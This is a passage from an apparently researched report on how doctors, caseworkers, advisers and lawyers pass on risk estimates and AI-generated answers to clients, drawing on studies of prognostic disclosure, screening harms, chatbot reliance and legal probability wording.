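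Many tools display no interval, though, and a doctor who knows that a tool's data included few people over 80 may reasonably hesitate to repeat its 30% to a patient that age without qualification. Saying "unlikely" would avoid false precision but lose most of the information. The doctor could instead say "roughly 30 in 100, but the tool's data included few people your age," which keeps the figure and tells the patient why to doubt it.

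## What professionals withhold or soften

Professionals lose some information by misreading scores, but they can also understand an estimate and choose to tell the client something else. A doctor who could tell the 84-year-old "roughly 30 in 100" may decide not to. The clearest measurements of this come from doctors' own estimates, not from AI outputs.

### Survival estimates for dying patients

For *Prognostic Disclosure to Patients with Cancer near the End of Life* (2001), Lamont and Christakis telephoned doctors who had just referred a cancer patient to one of five hospices in Chicago. They asked each doctor for a best estimate of how long the patient had to live. Twenty questions later, they asked what the doctor would say if the patient or family insisted on a specific estimate. The doctors gave their own best estimate for 300 patients.

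| What the doctor would tell the patient | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's own estimate | 111 | 37% |
| A longer survival time | 85 | 28.3% |
| A shorter survival time | 36 | 12% |
| No specific estimate | 68 | 22.7% |

Doctors would have changed their estimate for 40.3% of patients, and 70.2% of those changes were optimistic. The typical optimistic change added 31 days, and a quarter of optimistic changes added at least 60. The typical pessimistic change subtracted 19 days.

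The doctors' own estimates had a median survival of 75 days, and the estimates they would have given patients had a median of 90 days. The patients actually lived for a median of 26 days. Most of the error was therefore in the doctors' own estimates, whose median was almost three times the actual one. The median they would have shared was a fifth longer still. The comparison is rough because the 90-day median covers only the 232 patients who would have received an estimate. Still, the extra 15 days is more than half the time these patients typically had left.

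The doctors' private estimates were usually too long, so when a doctor gave a patient a shorter one, it may have been more accurate. Lamont and Christakis suggest that some experienced doctors know they tend to be optimistic and correct for it. But doctors lengthened their estimates more than twice as often as they shortened them, and they did so most for the patients they thought had the least time. Their private estimates averaged 81 days for patients who would have heard a longer figure and 128 days for those who would have heard a shorter one.

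Doctors who were less than 50% confident in their estimate had over four times the odds of giving no figure rather than a frank one. Each extra ten years of a patient's age cut those odds by about a third, so the 84-year-old might be more likely to get a frank figure than a patient of 60.

The doctors stated what they intended to say, and they may have said something different. Some may also have forgotten their first answer, though forgetting alone would probably have produced as many shorter figures as longer ones.

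An AI prediction might help doctors estimate survival more accurately. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, 51 oncologists estimated the survival of imaginary patients with advanced lung cancer, then saw a hypothetical machine-learning estimate. Their accuracy, judged against an established prognostic index, was 55% before they saw it and significantly higher afterwards. But a doctor with a better estimate could still add a month to it when speaking to the patient.

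### The harms of cancer screening

Doctors can also soften a message by leaving out a harm, such as *overdiagnosis* in cancer screening. Screening sometimes finds cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Nobody can tell at the time which cancers these are, so most people who have them get treatment that can only harm them.

For *There is nothing to worry about* (2011), Wegwarth and Gigerenzer arranged telephone consultations with 20 German gynecologists. The caller said her 55-year-old mother had been invited to breast screening, and asked about its benefits and harms. Seventeen strongly recommended it. Eight described it simply as harmless, five mentioned radiation, eight mentioned false results, and none mentioned overdiagnosis.

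Even accurate figures can give a lopsided picture. One gynecologist said that screening would cut the mother's risk of dying from breast cancer by 25%, and put the risk from radiation at one in 10,000. The 25% is a relative reduction, and in an early review of trials it corresponded to a fall from four deaths to three per 1,000 women. If the doctor had put both figures in the same form, the caller would have heard that screening prevents ten deaths and causes one cancer per 10,000 women. A later review that Wegwarth and Gigerenzer cite estimated that screening prevents only five deaths per 10,000 women over ten years, and leads to about 50 being overdiagnosed.

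That last figure is disputed because estimates of overdiagnosis depend heavily on researchers' assumptions. The study was also small, and the researchers took notes during the calls instead of recording them. But the caller had asked directly about harms. In pilot calls, gynecologists tended to become irritated when the caller repeated a question, so a patient who senses an omission may find it hard to press for an answer.

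American patients report similar omissions. Wegwarth and Gigerenzer (2013), in *Overdiagnosis and Overtreatment*, surveyed 317 people aged 50 to 69 whose doctors had invited them to cancer screening. Only 9.5% said their doctor had told them about overdiagnosis and the unnecessary treatment that follows, while 80% wanted to hear about the harms before being screened. Some patients may have forgotten what they were told, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The information could have affected their choices, since just over half said they would not start a screening program that led to more than one person being treated unnecessarily for each life saved.

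Some of these doctors could not have told patients the extent of overdiagnosis because they did not know it themselves. In a separate survey of 412 American primary care physicians, only 34% correctly estimated the extent of overdiagnosis from mammography, and 43% from the blood test for prostate cancer.

Some professionals know about overdiagnosis and decide how much to tell patients. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* (Piessens, Van den Bruel and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies of professionals' views. Professionals who believed strongly in screening tended to see overdiagnosis as a minor problem and to say little about it. Some feared that the information would confuse or frighten people. A doctor at a cancer research unit said that if women heard about the risks, "then no one would come". Some family doctors who opposed routine prostate testing stressed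 overdiagnosis to put men off the test. What a patient hears about the harms may therefore depend on what the doctor already thinks the patient should do.

Doctors' accounts of their own practice can hide what they leave out. In the surveys that Piessens and colleagues reviewed, 69–83% of professionals said they discussed overdiagnosis before screening. But when clinicians in one study listed the harms of screening without prompting, only 28% mentioned overdiagnosis for prostate cancer and 8% for bowel cancer. A doctor can sincerely agree that patients should hear about a harm yet not think of it during an appointment, much as the tellers in Graeber and colleagues' experiment valued information about reliability but didn't pass it on.

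Other omissions are deliberate. *Patient and Healthcare Provider Barriers in the LDCT Lung Cancer Screening Continuum* describes clinicians who thought the benefits of lung screening outweighed the risks and so did not "go into that so much with the patients". They may have been right for most people, but a patient who especially dreads surgery could weigh the same facts differently.

### Cancer percentages that appear on the doctor's screen

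A doctor with an algorithmic score has a specific figure to share or withhold. *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools* (Burns, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 English family doctors whose computers used patients' records to calculate their risk of six cancers. When the risk of any one cancer reached 2%, an alert showing the percentage interrupted the consultation. English guidelines recommend an urgent referral at 3%.

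The doctors disagreed about whom the percentage was for. One said, "this is for me to use, it's not for the patient to use". Another thought patients should know because "it's their risk". More commonly, doctors thought the percentage was unsuitable for patients, who might misunderstand it or become anxious. Doctors were more comfortable discussing the symptoms and risk factors behind the percentage.

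At the referral threshold, 97 of 100 patients don't have the cancer, so hearing the 3% figure could reassure someone who would otherwise hear only "urgent cancer referral". It could also lead a patient to skip the appointment, and some of the doctors worried about how to balance the two. If the doctor mentions only the cough and weight loss, the patient learns why the doctor is concerned, but not whether the risk is 3% or 50%.

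The doctors also doubted the score itself. It relied on symptoms that doctors had entered as codes, and one doctor called this coding "completely unreliable". A doctor who distrusts the score for that reason has grounds to qualify it or withhold it.

Burns and colleagues point out that the alert appears without anyone asking for it. Patients expect to hear the result of a blood test their doctor proposed, but they may not know that the computer has calculated anything, so they can't ask about it and the doctor may feel less obliged to mention it. The interviews can't show how often doctors in general keep the percentage to themselves, because the 18 doctors came from 70 invitations and may have been unusually interested in the tools.

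### Scores used to persuade

Doctors share risk scores more readily when the scores help them persuade patients. *From Calculation to Communication* (2024) reports interviews with 20 American physicians who between them used at least 20 risk calculators, most often one for heart disease. With patients, they generally used the results for motivation. They gave relatively little thought to the limits of the estimates, so their patients probably heard little about those limits.

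A high score may well persuade a patient to stop smoking, and if it is accurate, it also informs them. But a doctor who wants to motivate a patient has less reason to mention a low score, or an uncertainty interval that makes a high score less alarming. If doctors share only the scores that support their advice, patients as a group may get the impression that calculators always agree with doctors, even if each score they hear is accurate.

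Doctors can also use a score to explain a decision they have already made. Moriarty, Castleton and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 family doctors in England for *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice*. One used a sore throat score mainly to explain to patients why they weren't getting antibiotics: "I don't use that, necessarily, for my own clinical judgement". The doctor found that patients accepted the refusal better this way, but those patients may also have believed that the decision was based on the score.

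### Predictions of death sent to oncologists

Machine-learning predictions can change what doctors discuss with patients, even if patients never hear the predictions. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial with 78 cancer clinicians and 14,607 patients at the University of Pennsylvania. An algorithm predicted each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. The researchers wanted to prompt "serious illness conversations" about what patients understand about their prognosis and what matters to them.

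The clinics joined in random order. Once a clinic had joined, the system worked like this:

1. Every Thursday, each clinician received an email comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues'.
2. The email linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week who had the highest predicted risk, provided it was at least 10%.
3. On the morning of the appointment, the clinician got a text message suggesting a conversation, unless they had opted out or had held one recently.

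Among high-risk patients, conversations rose from 3.6% of appointments to 15.2%. The kidney transplant tool in Berlin, which was in a tab that doctors rarely opened, had no clear effect. The reminders may explain much of the difference, but Manz and colleagues can't separate the effect of the reminders from that of the predictions.

The trial does not establish whether patients learned of the prediction, because the researchers counted conversations from notes in the medical records and did not measure what clinicians said about the algorithm or the risk. The clinicians may not have had a figure to pass on. The published description of their list mentions patients' identities, earlier conversations and a box for opting out of reminders, but no percentage. The list described the patients as people "who may benefit" from a conversation.

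The median predicted risk of dying within six months was 36% among the high-risk patients, so most of them were predicted to survive that long. A clinician who took the list to mean "these patients are dying" would have been too pessimistic about the typical patient on it. A good conversation could still improve a patient's understanding of their prognosis without mentioning a number, but only a study that asked patients what they understood could show whether it did.

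This matters because of the effect on treatment. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* followed 20,506 patients and found that the share receiving systemic cancer therapy, such as chemotherapy, at the end of life fell from 10.4% to 7.5%. Those patients may have wanted this once someone had asked them. But an AI output helped decide who was asked, and nobody knows how many patients had the chance to question it.

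The pattern extends beyond one hospital system. In *Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality*, physicians who received a message about a patient's high risk of death within 30 days were five times as likely to discuss goals of care before the patient went home. The study compared similar patients rather than randomizing them, so other differences may have contributed.

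### Why professionals hold back

Professionals often say they want to protect patients from distress. In *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool*, clinicians interviewed about another model, which predicts death within six months, worried that poor communication of its predictions would upset patients. They also thought an objective prediction could ease their own distress when planning end-of-life care. In *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, some trainee doctors feared that patients could be harmed by learning early in an illness that their time was limited.

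Preserving hope can harm patients. Lamont and Christakis cite a study of 917 people with advanced cancer, in which those who were too optimistic about their prognosis often asked for treatments that most doctors would consider futile. Yet patients with cancer want their doctors to give detailed prognoses and to be optimistic. When the prognosis is poor, a doctor may not be able to do both.

Fear of liability can give doctors a reason to calculate a risk when they can act on it and to avoid calculating it when they can't. One doctor whom Moriarty and colleagues interviewed liked having a score to show a coroner if a patient on blood-thinning drugs had a stroke. The same doctor worried about being blamed for identifying a patient as likely to relapse into depression and then doing nothing. Fear of liability usually encourages cancer screening despite the risk of overdiagnosis, because a patient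 can sue over a missed cancer but will probably never find out that a treated one was harmless.

Doctors may also stay silent because they lack confidence in the estimate, as in the hospice study.

### Do clients think less of an uncertain adviser?

Professionals may also want to look competent, though they are unlikely to say so in interviews. A doctor might fear that "somewhere between 18 and 45 in 100" sounds like ignorance. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies with 4,806 people to test whether that fear is justified. Participants received advice about an uncertain event and then rated it or chose between advisers.

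People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* notes one exception: people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably".

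In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had people choose between their own forecast and an adviser's. In all but one study, people favoured the adviser's forecast more when it came with a confidence interval, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. So a doctor probably won't lose the patient's confidence by saying firmly "the best estimate is 30 in 100, and it could be anywhere from 18 to 45", but may lose some by saying "I'm not sure, maybe 30%".

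These participants were not patients, and a forecast of one's own death may feel different from the forecasts they judged. The experiments also measured reactions to the advice, but professionals may worry more about how they will look once the outcome is known.

Collins and Mandel had 258 people read about a financial adviser's forecast for a stock. When the adviser had called a large rise "unlikely" rather than giving it "about a 20% chance", people found the adviser less credible if the stock rose and more credible if it fell. When the adviser had given a high probability, the wording made no difference.

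If a doctor's 20% estimates are well calibrated, the event won't happen four times out of five, so saying "unlikely" would help the doctor's reputation more often than it hurt. A doctor who cares about looking right could therefore have a reason to say "unlikely" even though "20%" informs the patient better. The experiment tested only how people judge advisers, so it doesn't show whether doctors respond to this incentive.

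### The case for discretion

Some patients don't want to be told their risk as a number. Moriarty and colleagues also interviewed 23 people who had experienced depression, and most of them, like most of the doctors, thought that numerical risks were not appropriate or necessary for everyone. One said that people "glaze over" when they hear percentages and that "low, medium, and high" was enough. Others worried about how an anxious person would react to a "red" rating. Several stressed that learning of a high risk helps only if there is a plan for dealing with it.

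One family doctor feared that patients would come across a frightening score in their online records with nobody there to explain it. A professional who withholds a score until the next appointment, or until they have found out what the patient wants to know, may help the patient understand it better.

The accuracy of the estimate also matters. The hospice doctors' estimates were so inaccurate that even a frank doctor would have left most patients expecting far too much time. Lamont and Christakis question the value of encouraging doctors to share inaccurate information, and they call for better predictions as well as franker conversations. If an AI tool performs poorly for people like the patient, it may be better to leave out its score than to repeat it without mentioning this.

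None of these arguments applies to the hospice doctors who would have changed or withheld their estimate, because Lamont and Christakis asked what they would do if the patient or family *insisted* on one. The arguments also don't apply to the gynecologists, whose caller had asked about harms. Discretion is harder to defend when professionals guess what the client wants or ignore it than when they find out.

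The trainee doctors thought that whether to hear an AI's survival estimate "has to be the patient's choice". Patients can make that choice only if they know the estimate exists. The 84-year-old's doctor could say, "I have a rough estimate of your chances over the next five years. Would you like to hear it?" Most of the family doctors in Moriarty and colleagues' study thought it important to give figures to patients who ask for them, but patients may not know to ask if their doctor never mentions the estimate.

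## What happens when professionals pass on AI-written answers

A doctor has to put a risk score into words for a patient. An AI-written answer is already in words, so a professional can read it aloud, edit it or send it unchanged. This saves work, but the professional is then judging an answer that looks finished instead of thinking one through, and can pass on an error or reject a correct answer.

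### Caseworkers with good and bad chatbots

Gosciak and colleagues measured both mistakes in a randomized experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles. The caseworkers, who had about four years' experience on average, answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. The questions were hard because the researchers based the topics on errors that auditors find in real cases. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment.

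Thirty-one caseworkers answered the questions without suggestions. The other 94 saw a suggestion beside each question, which appeared gradually as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had generated the suggestions in advance with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For each question, they picked the most helpful correct suggestion and, if there were any wrong ones, the most plausible of those. This let them control how often each caseworker's chatbot was right.

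| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points. But once a chatbot was right more than about 80% of the time, caseworkers scored lower than they would have by accepting every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, caseworkers got 22% right alone and 65% right when they saw only correct suggestions, so they still got about a third wrong with the right answer in front of them.

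To measure the harm from wrong suggestions, the researchers looked at the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen one.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 18.5% |

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, from 75% to 30%. Only four questions were easy, so the size of that drop is uncertain, but accuracy also fell on the medium and hard questions.

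The caseworkers therefore blocked some of the chatbot's errors and some of its correct answers. Suppose a chatbot is right with probability p, and caseworkers respond to it as they did on these 35 questions. The share of correct answers after the caseworker's review is:

0.73p + 0.185(1 − p)

Clients would get more correct answers from a caseworker who uses the chatbot than from the chatbot directly only if the chatbot answers less than about 41% of questions correctly. On the easy questions, where caseworkers knew more themselves, this threshold rises to about 67%.

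That calculation is harsh on the caseworkers, because the researchers asked them not to look anything up. In practice, a caseworker who doubts an answer can check the policy manual, ask a colleague or tell the client they aren't sure. The participants chose answers on a screen and never spoke to a client, so the experiment can't show what they would have said.

Still, caseworkers would first have to know which answers to doubt, and they showed little sign of this. Their estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Those who had agreed more often in the past were more likely to agree again. Caseworkers with a chatbot spent about as long on each question as the control group (37 seconds against 38),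 although they had more to read, so they probably did little extra checking.

Automation bias may be stronger here than in the experiment with endoscopists described earlier. Wrong AI advice cut the endoscopists' odds of a correct diagnosis by 46%, and it cut the caseworkers' odds of a correct answer across the 35 questions by 63%. The tasks were very different, but one plausible reason for the gap is that an endoscopist can look at the growth and see whether the AI's label fits. A caseworker without the manual can only check the chatbot's explanation against memory. The same is true of a lawyer who reads an AI-written summary of cases without opening them.

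The experiment may also make real chatbots look better than they are. The researchers modeled it on a chatbot built by a company called Nava and tested that chatbot on the same questions. It answered 85% correctly when the questions were multiple choice, but 76% when it had to write its own answers, as it would for a caseworker.

In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues studied 61 caseworkers who had access to the chatbot for 14 weeks. About 65% used it, sending 14 questions each on average, and use declined over time. Its answers were at a 10th to 12th grade reading level, above the recommended 8th grade level. They were much easier to read than the policy manuals, but many clients would still need the caseworker to simplify them, and the caseworker could leave out a condition or exception in doing so.

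### Drafted replies to patients

When an AI system drafts a message, the professional's review is the last check before the client reads it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) with 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area. The physicians handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

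Each of the four faulty drafts was left unfixed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician fixed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

Omissions are probably harder to catch than inaccuracies, because the physician has to think of something that isn't on the screen. The simulation can't establish this, since it had only four faulty drafts and most of the physicians missed the fault in each. The physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was waiting. But faults may be rarer in practice than four in 18 drafts, which would give physicians less reason to stay alert.

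These errors reach patients only if professionals use the drafts, and often they don't. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined computer logs for 75 health professionals in New York City from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. Changing the AI's instructions raised use from 12% to 20%. Physicians preferred shorter drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

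*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found the same low use in other live pilots, and reported that nearly all drafts needed editing before clinicians sent them. This is compatible with the simulation, in which physicians let so many faults through, because a physician can shorten a draft and add a personal detail while leaving its error in place. If professionals also discard the drafts that look bad, the errors that reach patients will mostly be ones that look plausible.

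*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study, estimated how much editing AI drafts would need before doctors could send what they would have written themselves. Four clinicians wrote careful replies to 300 real patient messages, without the usual time pressure, and the researchers compared these replies with AI drafts. For three small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, only 7% of the content of a typical draft matched the clinician's reply. The draft also contained only 26% of what the clinician had written, so the doctor would have to delete most of the draft and add most of the reply.

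The drafts did better on broad themes, such as medical assessment or planning, and covered 74% of those in the clinicians' replies. When the researchers trained the models on 144,000 past conversations from the hospital, the share of the draft that matched the clinician's reply rose to 15%, but the share of the reply that the draft contained fell to 16%. Doctors would then have less to delete but more to add, which is worse overall if they tend to overlook omissions. Larger models may do better.

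The drafts seldom included the questions a clinician would ask. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux and had constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require some adjustment to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

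The Dartmouth team did not observe doctors editing, but plans to study how long they spend on it. Its estimate assumes that a doctor would restore everything the draft left out. A busy doctor might accept a draft that differs from what they would have written, sometimes with good reason, since two good doctors can answer the same message differently. But Biro and colleagues' simulation suggests that some doctors would also have sent the advice about diet. The woman would then have received a polite and plausible message, and nobody would have asked her about pregnancy.

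### A second person checks the answer

Some organizations add another human check. Caddy is an AI assistant for advisers at Citizens Advice, a British charity network that helps people with problems such as debt and welfare benefits. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes how it works:

1. An adviser types in a question about a client's problem.
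2. Caddy searches two trusted websites, one from the government and one from Citizens Advice, and drafts an answer with links.
3. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any edits or context, and approves or rejects it.
4. If the supervisor approves, the adviser sees the answer along with the added context.
5. The adviser explains it to the client, and can rephrase it to suit them.

The supervisor can add a caveat that the AI left out, or notice that an answer doesn't fit the client. But nobody checks what the adviser then tells the client, so the adviser could still leave out the opening words "If you live alone" from an approved answer.

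*Caddy*, a summary from the British government's science and technology department (DSIT), gives early results from a randomized trial of Caddy, an AI assistant for customer service. Supervisors could pass on 80% of its answers without revisions, and advisers got them in about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were 1.5 times as likely to resolve clients' problems. They were also more than twice as likely as a control group to say they felt confident in their advice, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*.

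The 80% is the share of Caddy's answers that supervisors approved. Stanford Law School wrongly treats it as the share that were correct. If supervisors caught every faulty answer and rejected no good ones, 20 in 100 answers were faulty. If they caught only half of the faulty ones and still rejected no good ones, 40 in 100 were faulty, including 20 of the 80 they approved. Supervisors at Citizens Advice may well be better at spotting faulty answers than the physicians in Biro and colleagues' simulation, since they have links to the sources and checking is their job. But the reported results don't include an independent test of the approved answers.

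They also don't include what advisers told clients or what clients understood. The rise in advisers' confidence is good for clients only if the advice is sound, and the Los Angeles caseworkers were poor judges of whether their chatbot was reliable. Advisers may also question an answer less once a supervisor has approved it. If a supervisor and an adviser each independently caught a third of errors, 44% would get past both, rising to 67% if the adviser stopped checking because the supervisor already had.

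A second check also takes time that these organizations don't have. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) lists reducing demands on supervisors as one of the system's aims, yet supervisors review every draft. In early 2025, the developers were exploring whether experienced advisers could approve answers themselves in low-risk cases. They also hoped to build a bank of vetted answers that would need no further review, and perhaps let clients use it directly.

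British debt advisers have tested using AI to put their spoken advice into writing. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes two pilots that produced more than 500 letters, each summarizing a conversation and listing the client's next steps. Over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. An adviser who has just had the conversation should be more likely to notice an omission than a doctor who opens a stranger's message. The client can also check the letter against what they remember. But the pilot figures don't show whether the advisers noticed everything that was missing.

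### Community health workers in India

ASHABot's supervisors have a much smaller role than Caddy's, since they see only the questions that the chatbot can't answer. Ramjee and colleagues found that even this was too much for them. The bot sent a worker the supervisors' answer only after at least three of them agreed. They reached agreement on only 19 questions, and it took about 59 hours on average. By then, the workers had usually found an answer elsewhere.

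At first, the workers checked the bot's other answers themselves, by asking it questions they could already answer or comparing its replies with handbooks and doctors' advice. As it kept passing these tests, they checked less, although their training had warned them that it could be wrong. One worker, visiting a pregnant woman with anemia who wanted to know what to eat, asked the bot and promptly passed on its list of lentils, rice, eggs and fish. Checking less is reasonable when a source has proved reliable, but it makes a rare error more likely to reach a client.

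ASHABot replies in both text and voice, and Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India’s frontline health workers* reports that workers often play the voice notes aloud to patients. When a worker plays the recording instead of restating the answer, the patient hears every caveat in it. But the worker has to add an explanation to simplify the answer or adapt it to the patient, and the recording answers the worker's question, which may differ slightly from the patient's.

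A recording can also add to the pressure on a patient. Microsoft says voice notes about long-acting contraception have helped persuade hesitant women to start it. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) argue that persuading a woman differs from counseling her well, and that an informed refusal is a legitimate outcome. They had an actor phone 20 health workers in Rajasthan and raise concerns about family planning. The workers often returned to health risks, denied the concern or listed medical options with little explanation. These calls involved no AI output, but when the same workers later tried a chatbot for practicing such conversations, several suggested playing its audio to patients' families.

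In another case from Microsoft's account, a woman told a health worker that she had missed her period for two months but wasn't pregnant. Information from the bot gave the worker the confidence to assure the woman that she had nothing to worry about. The bot's answer may have justified that assurance, or it may have included advice on when she should see a doctor. Knowing whether anything was lost would require both the bot's answer and the worker's words.

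### The same advice in four voices

How much a worker trusts an answer can depend on who seems to be giving it. Wadhwa et al. showed 61 Indian health workers, none of whom had used this kind of chatbot before, mock-ups of WhatsApp conversations with four versions of the same advice for each question. One version gave the advice plainly, and another attributed it to most health workers in the area ("84% ASHAs in your block"). A third presented it as the experience of a fellow worker such as "Radhika", and a fourth as health department guidelines.

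Each worker saw four conversations, about half of which contained wrong advice, and said whether they would follow the advice in each. The table combines results for routine and more ambiguous questions, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| How the chatbot presented the advice | Workers followed correct advice | Workers followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
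| As what most local workers do | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| As a fellow worker's experience | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| As health department guidelines | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The workers liked the fellow worker's version best. It won 53 of its 61 comparisons with other versions, while the health department's version won 11. But the workers were least able to tell good advice from bad in the fellow worker's version. One worker read that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this and was confused, but she accepted it because another health worker had supposedly given the same advice, and she thought it might be a new rule. In a real visit, a child could have gone without the vaccine.

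The formal version seems to have worked by interrupting the workers' routine. One worker who already knew the right answer said the official style made her slow down and compare, which is how she noticed the mistake.

It would be risky to conclude that chatbots for health workers should sound like the government. Each group was small, and the workers gave yes-or-no answers about mock-ups instead of advising anyone. In the real ASHABot trial, the government's involvement seems to have made workers less critical. ASHABot's welcome messages stressed its partnership with the state health ministry, and one worker reasoned that "whatever the government says is correct." Its name on WhatsApp means "a female friend of ASHAs", so it has both official backing and a friendly persona. People may also stop pausing at a formal tone after reading it every day for months.

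### Caveats that nobody counted

These studies counted correct answers, approvals, edits or decisions to follow advice. None measured how often a caveat in an AI's answer reached the client, though a few came close.

In Gosciak and colleagues' experiment, the correct answer to four of each caseworker's 45 questions depended on the client's circumstances. Among adults, for example, only those who are over 60 or legally disabled can deduct the cost of travel to medical appointments. Caseworkers did worse on these questions than on the rest, with or without suggestions. But they only had to apply the condition to one client, and the experiment didn't test whether they would have told the client about it.

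Ramjee and colleagues counted incomplete answers separately when they tested ASHABot before its release. Field workers reviewed 299 answers, excluding those in which the bot replied that it didn't know. Nine were inaccurate and 17 were accurate but incomplete. Counting only the inaccurate answers would have missed about two-thirds of the flawed ones. These were the bot's original answers, before any health worker had shortened them for a client.

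Researchers often measure how much of a drafted message the clinician changed, but this can't distinguish a useful cut from a harmful one. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* gives an example in which a physician replaced a 103-word draft about knee and elbow pain with a 59-word reply. The draft contained pleasantries, directions for finding test results, an automatic note about the AI's involvement and a suggestion that the patient might need an X-ray. Cutting the pleasantries could count as the same amount of editing as cutting the X-ray suggestion.

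Seegmiller and colleagues' list of themes offers a better starting point. One theme is "contingency planning", advice about what to do if things change, such as calling the clinic if you feel dizzy. Researchers could mark every such statement in a set of drafts and check which ones remain in the messages doctors send. The Dartmouth study instead compared the drafts with replies that clinicians had written separately, so it shows what doctors would have included but not what they would have removed.

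Suppose the 84-year-old messages the doctor about the operation, and an AI drafts a reply with the risk, the interval and the warning about age. The doctor finds it too long and cuts it to "The tool puts your risk of dying within five years at about 30%." The shortened message contains no errors, so a study that counted only errors would record it as a success.

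## How lawyers pass on predictions and AI research

A lawyer advising a client usually passes on a forecast of what a court would do, the legal reasoning and past cases behind it, and a recommendation to sue, settle or give up. AI tools can now help with all three. If a tool invents a past case, anyone can discover the error by looking the case up. A bad forecast is much harder to expose, because even a claim with a 70% chance of success fails three times in ten.

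Legal predictions also have caveats that clients may never hear. Fore (2019) points out in *A Court Would Likely (60-75%) Find* that a lawyer's prediction assumes the court will know all the relevant facts and law and will apply the law as earlier judges did. A client who hears "you would probably win" may not realize that the prediction leaves out the chance that the judge will make a mistake.

### What "likely" means in legal advice

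Lawyers usually give forecasts in words. Of the legal writing guides that Fore examined, thirteen use or recommend "probably" and seven "likely". But lawyers have no agreed meaning for such words, and Fore asks whether "unlikely" means a 49% chance of success, 33% or 20%. American ethics rules require lawyers to explain matters well enough for clients to make informed decisions, and Fore questions whether clients can do so if they have misunderstood their chances of success.

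The same word can even have different official meanings for a lawyer and the person reading the lawyer's letter. When accountants audit a company, they ask its lawyers about the cases it might lose. Under American Bar Association policy, a lawyer should call a loss "probable" only if the company's chances of winning are "slight". Accounting standards define "probable" as "likely to occur", which is a much weaker claim.

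Lawyers avoid percentages partly because, like the intelligence analysts described earlier, they fear that numbers would look scientific. One of the guides puts the objection more bluntly: "We're lawyers, not bookies." Fore replies that a lawyer with an opinion can always express it as a range, and that sophisticated clients already know how uncertain legal opinions are.

Tax lawyers have come closest to a shared scale of likelihood. When they write that a tax position "should" succeed, commentators take this to mean a chance of roughly 70–80%. "Substantial authority" for a position means a chance of about 40%, but a client who didn't know this could easily think the position would probably succeed.

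Fore proposes a scale for legal advice in general, in which "likely" means 60–75%. Lawyers would write the range beside the word. Fore based the ranges on scales from other fields and on research with other kinds of readers, and called for surveys of lawyers and clients. No such academic survey seems to have followed.

Balance Legal Capital, a litigation funder, had already run a survey. Litigation funders pay for lawsuits in return for a share of the winnings. The company has to judge cases partly from what lawyers write about them, so it has an interest in persuading lawyers to use numbers. *Litigation Superforecasting Survey Results Part 1* (Rothkopf, 2018), written by the funder's managing partner, reports 250 responses from solicitors, barristers, companies and other users of legal advice around the world.

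Respondents assigned a percentage to each of ten phrases, shown in random order. Their figures for "significant likelihood" ranged from below 25% to nearly 100%. People who receive legal advice tended to assign higher probabilities than the solicitors and barristers who give it. If the same happens in practice, clients will tend to think their cases are stronger than their lawyers meant.

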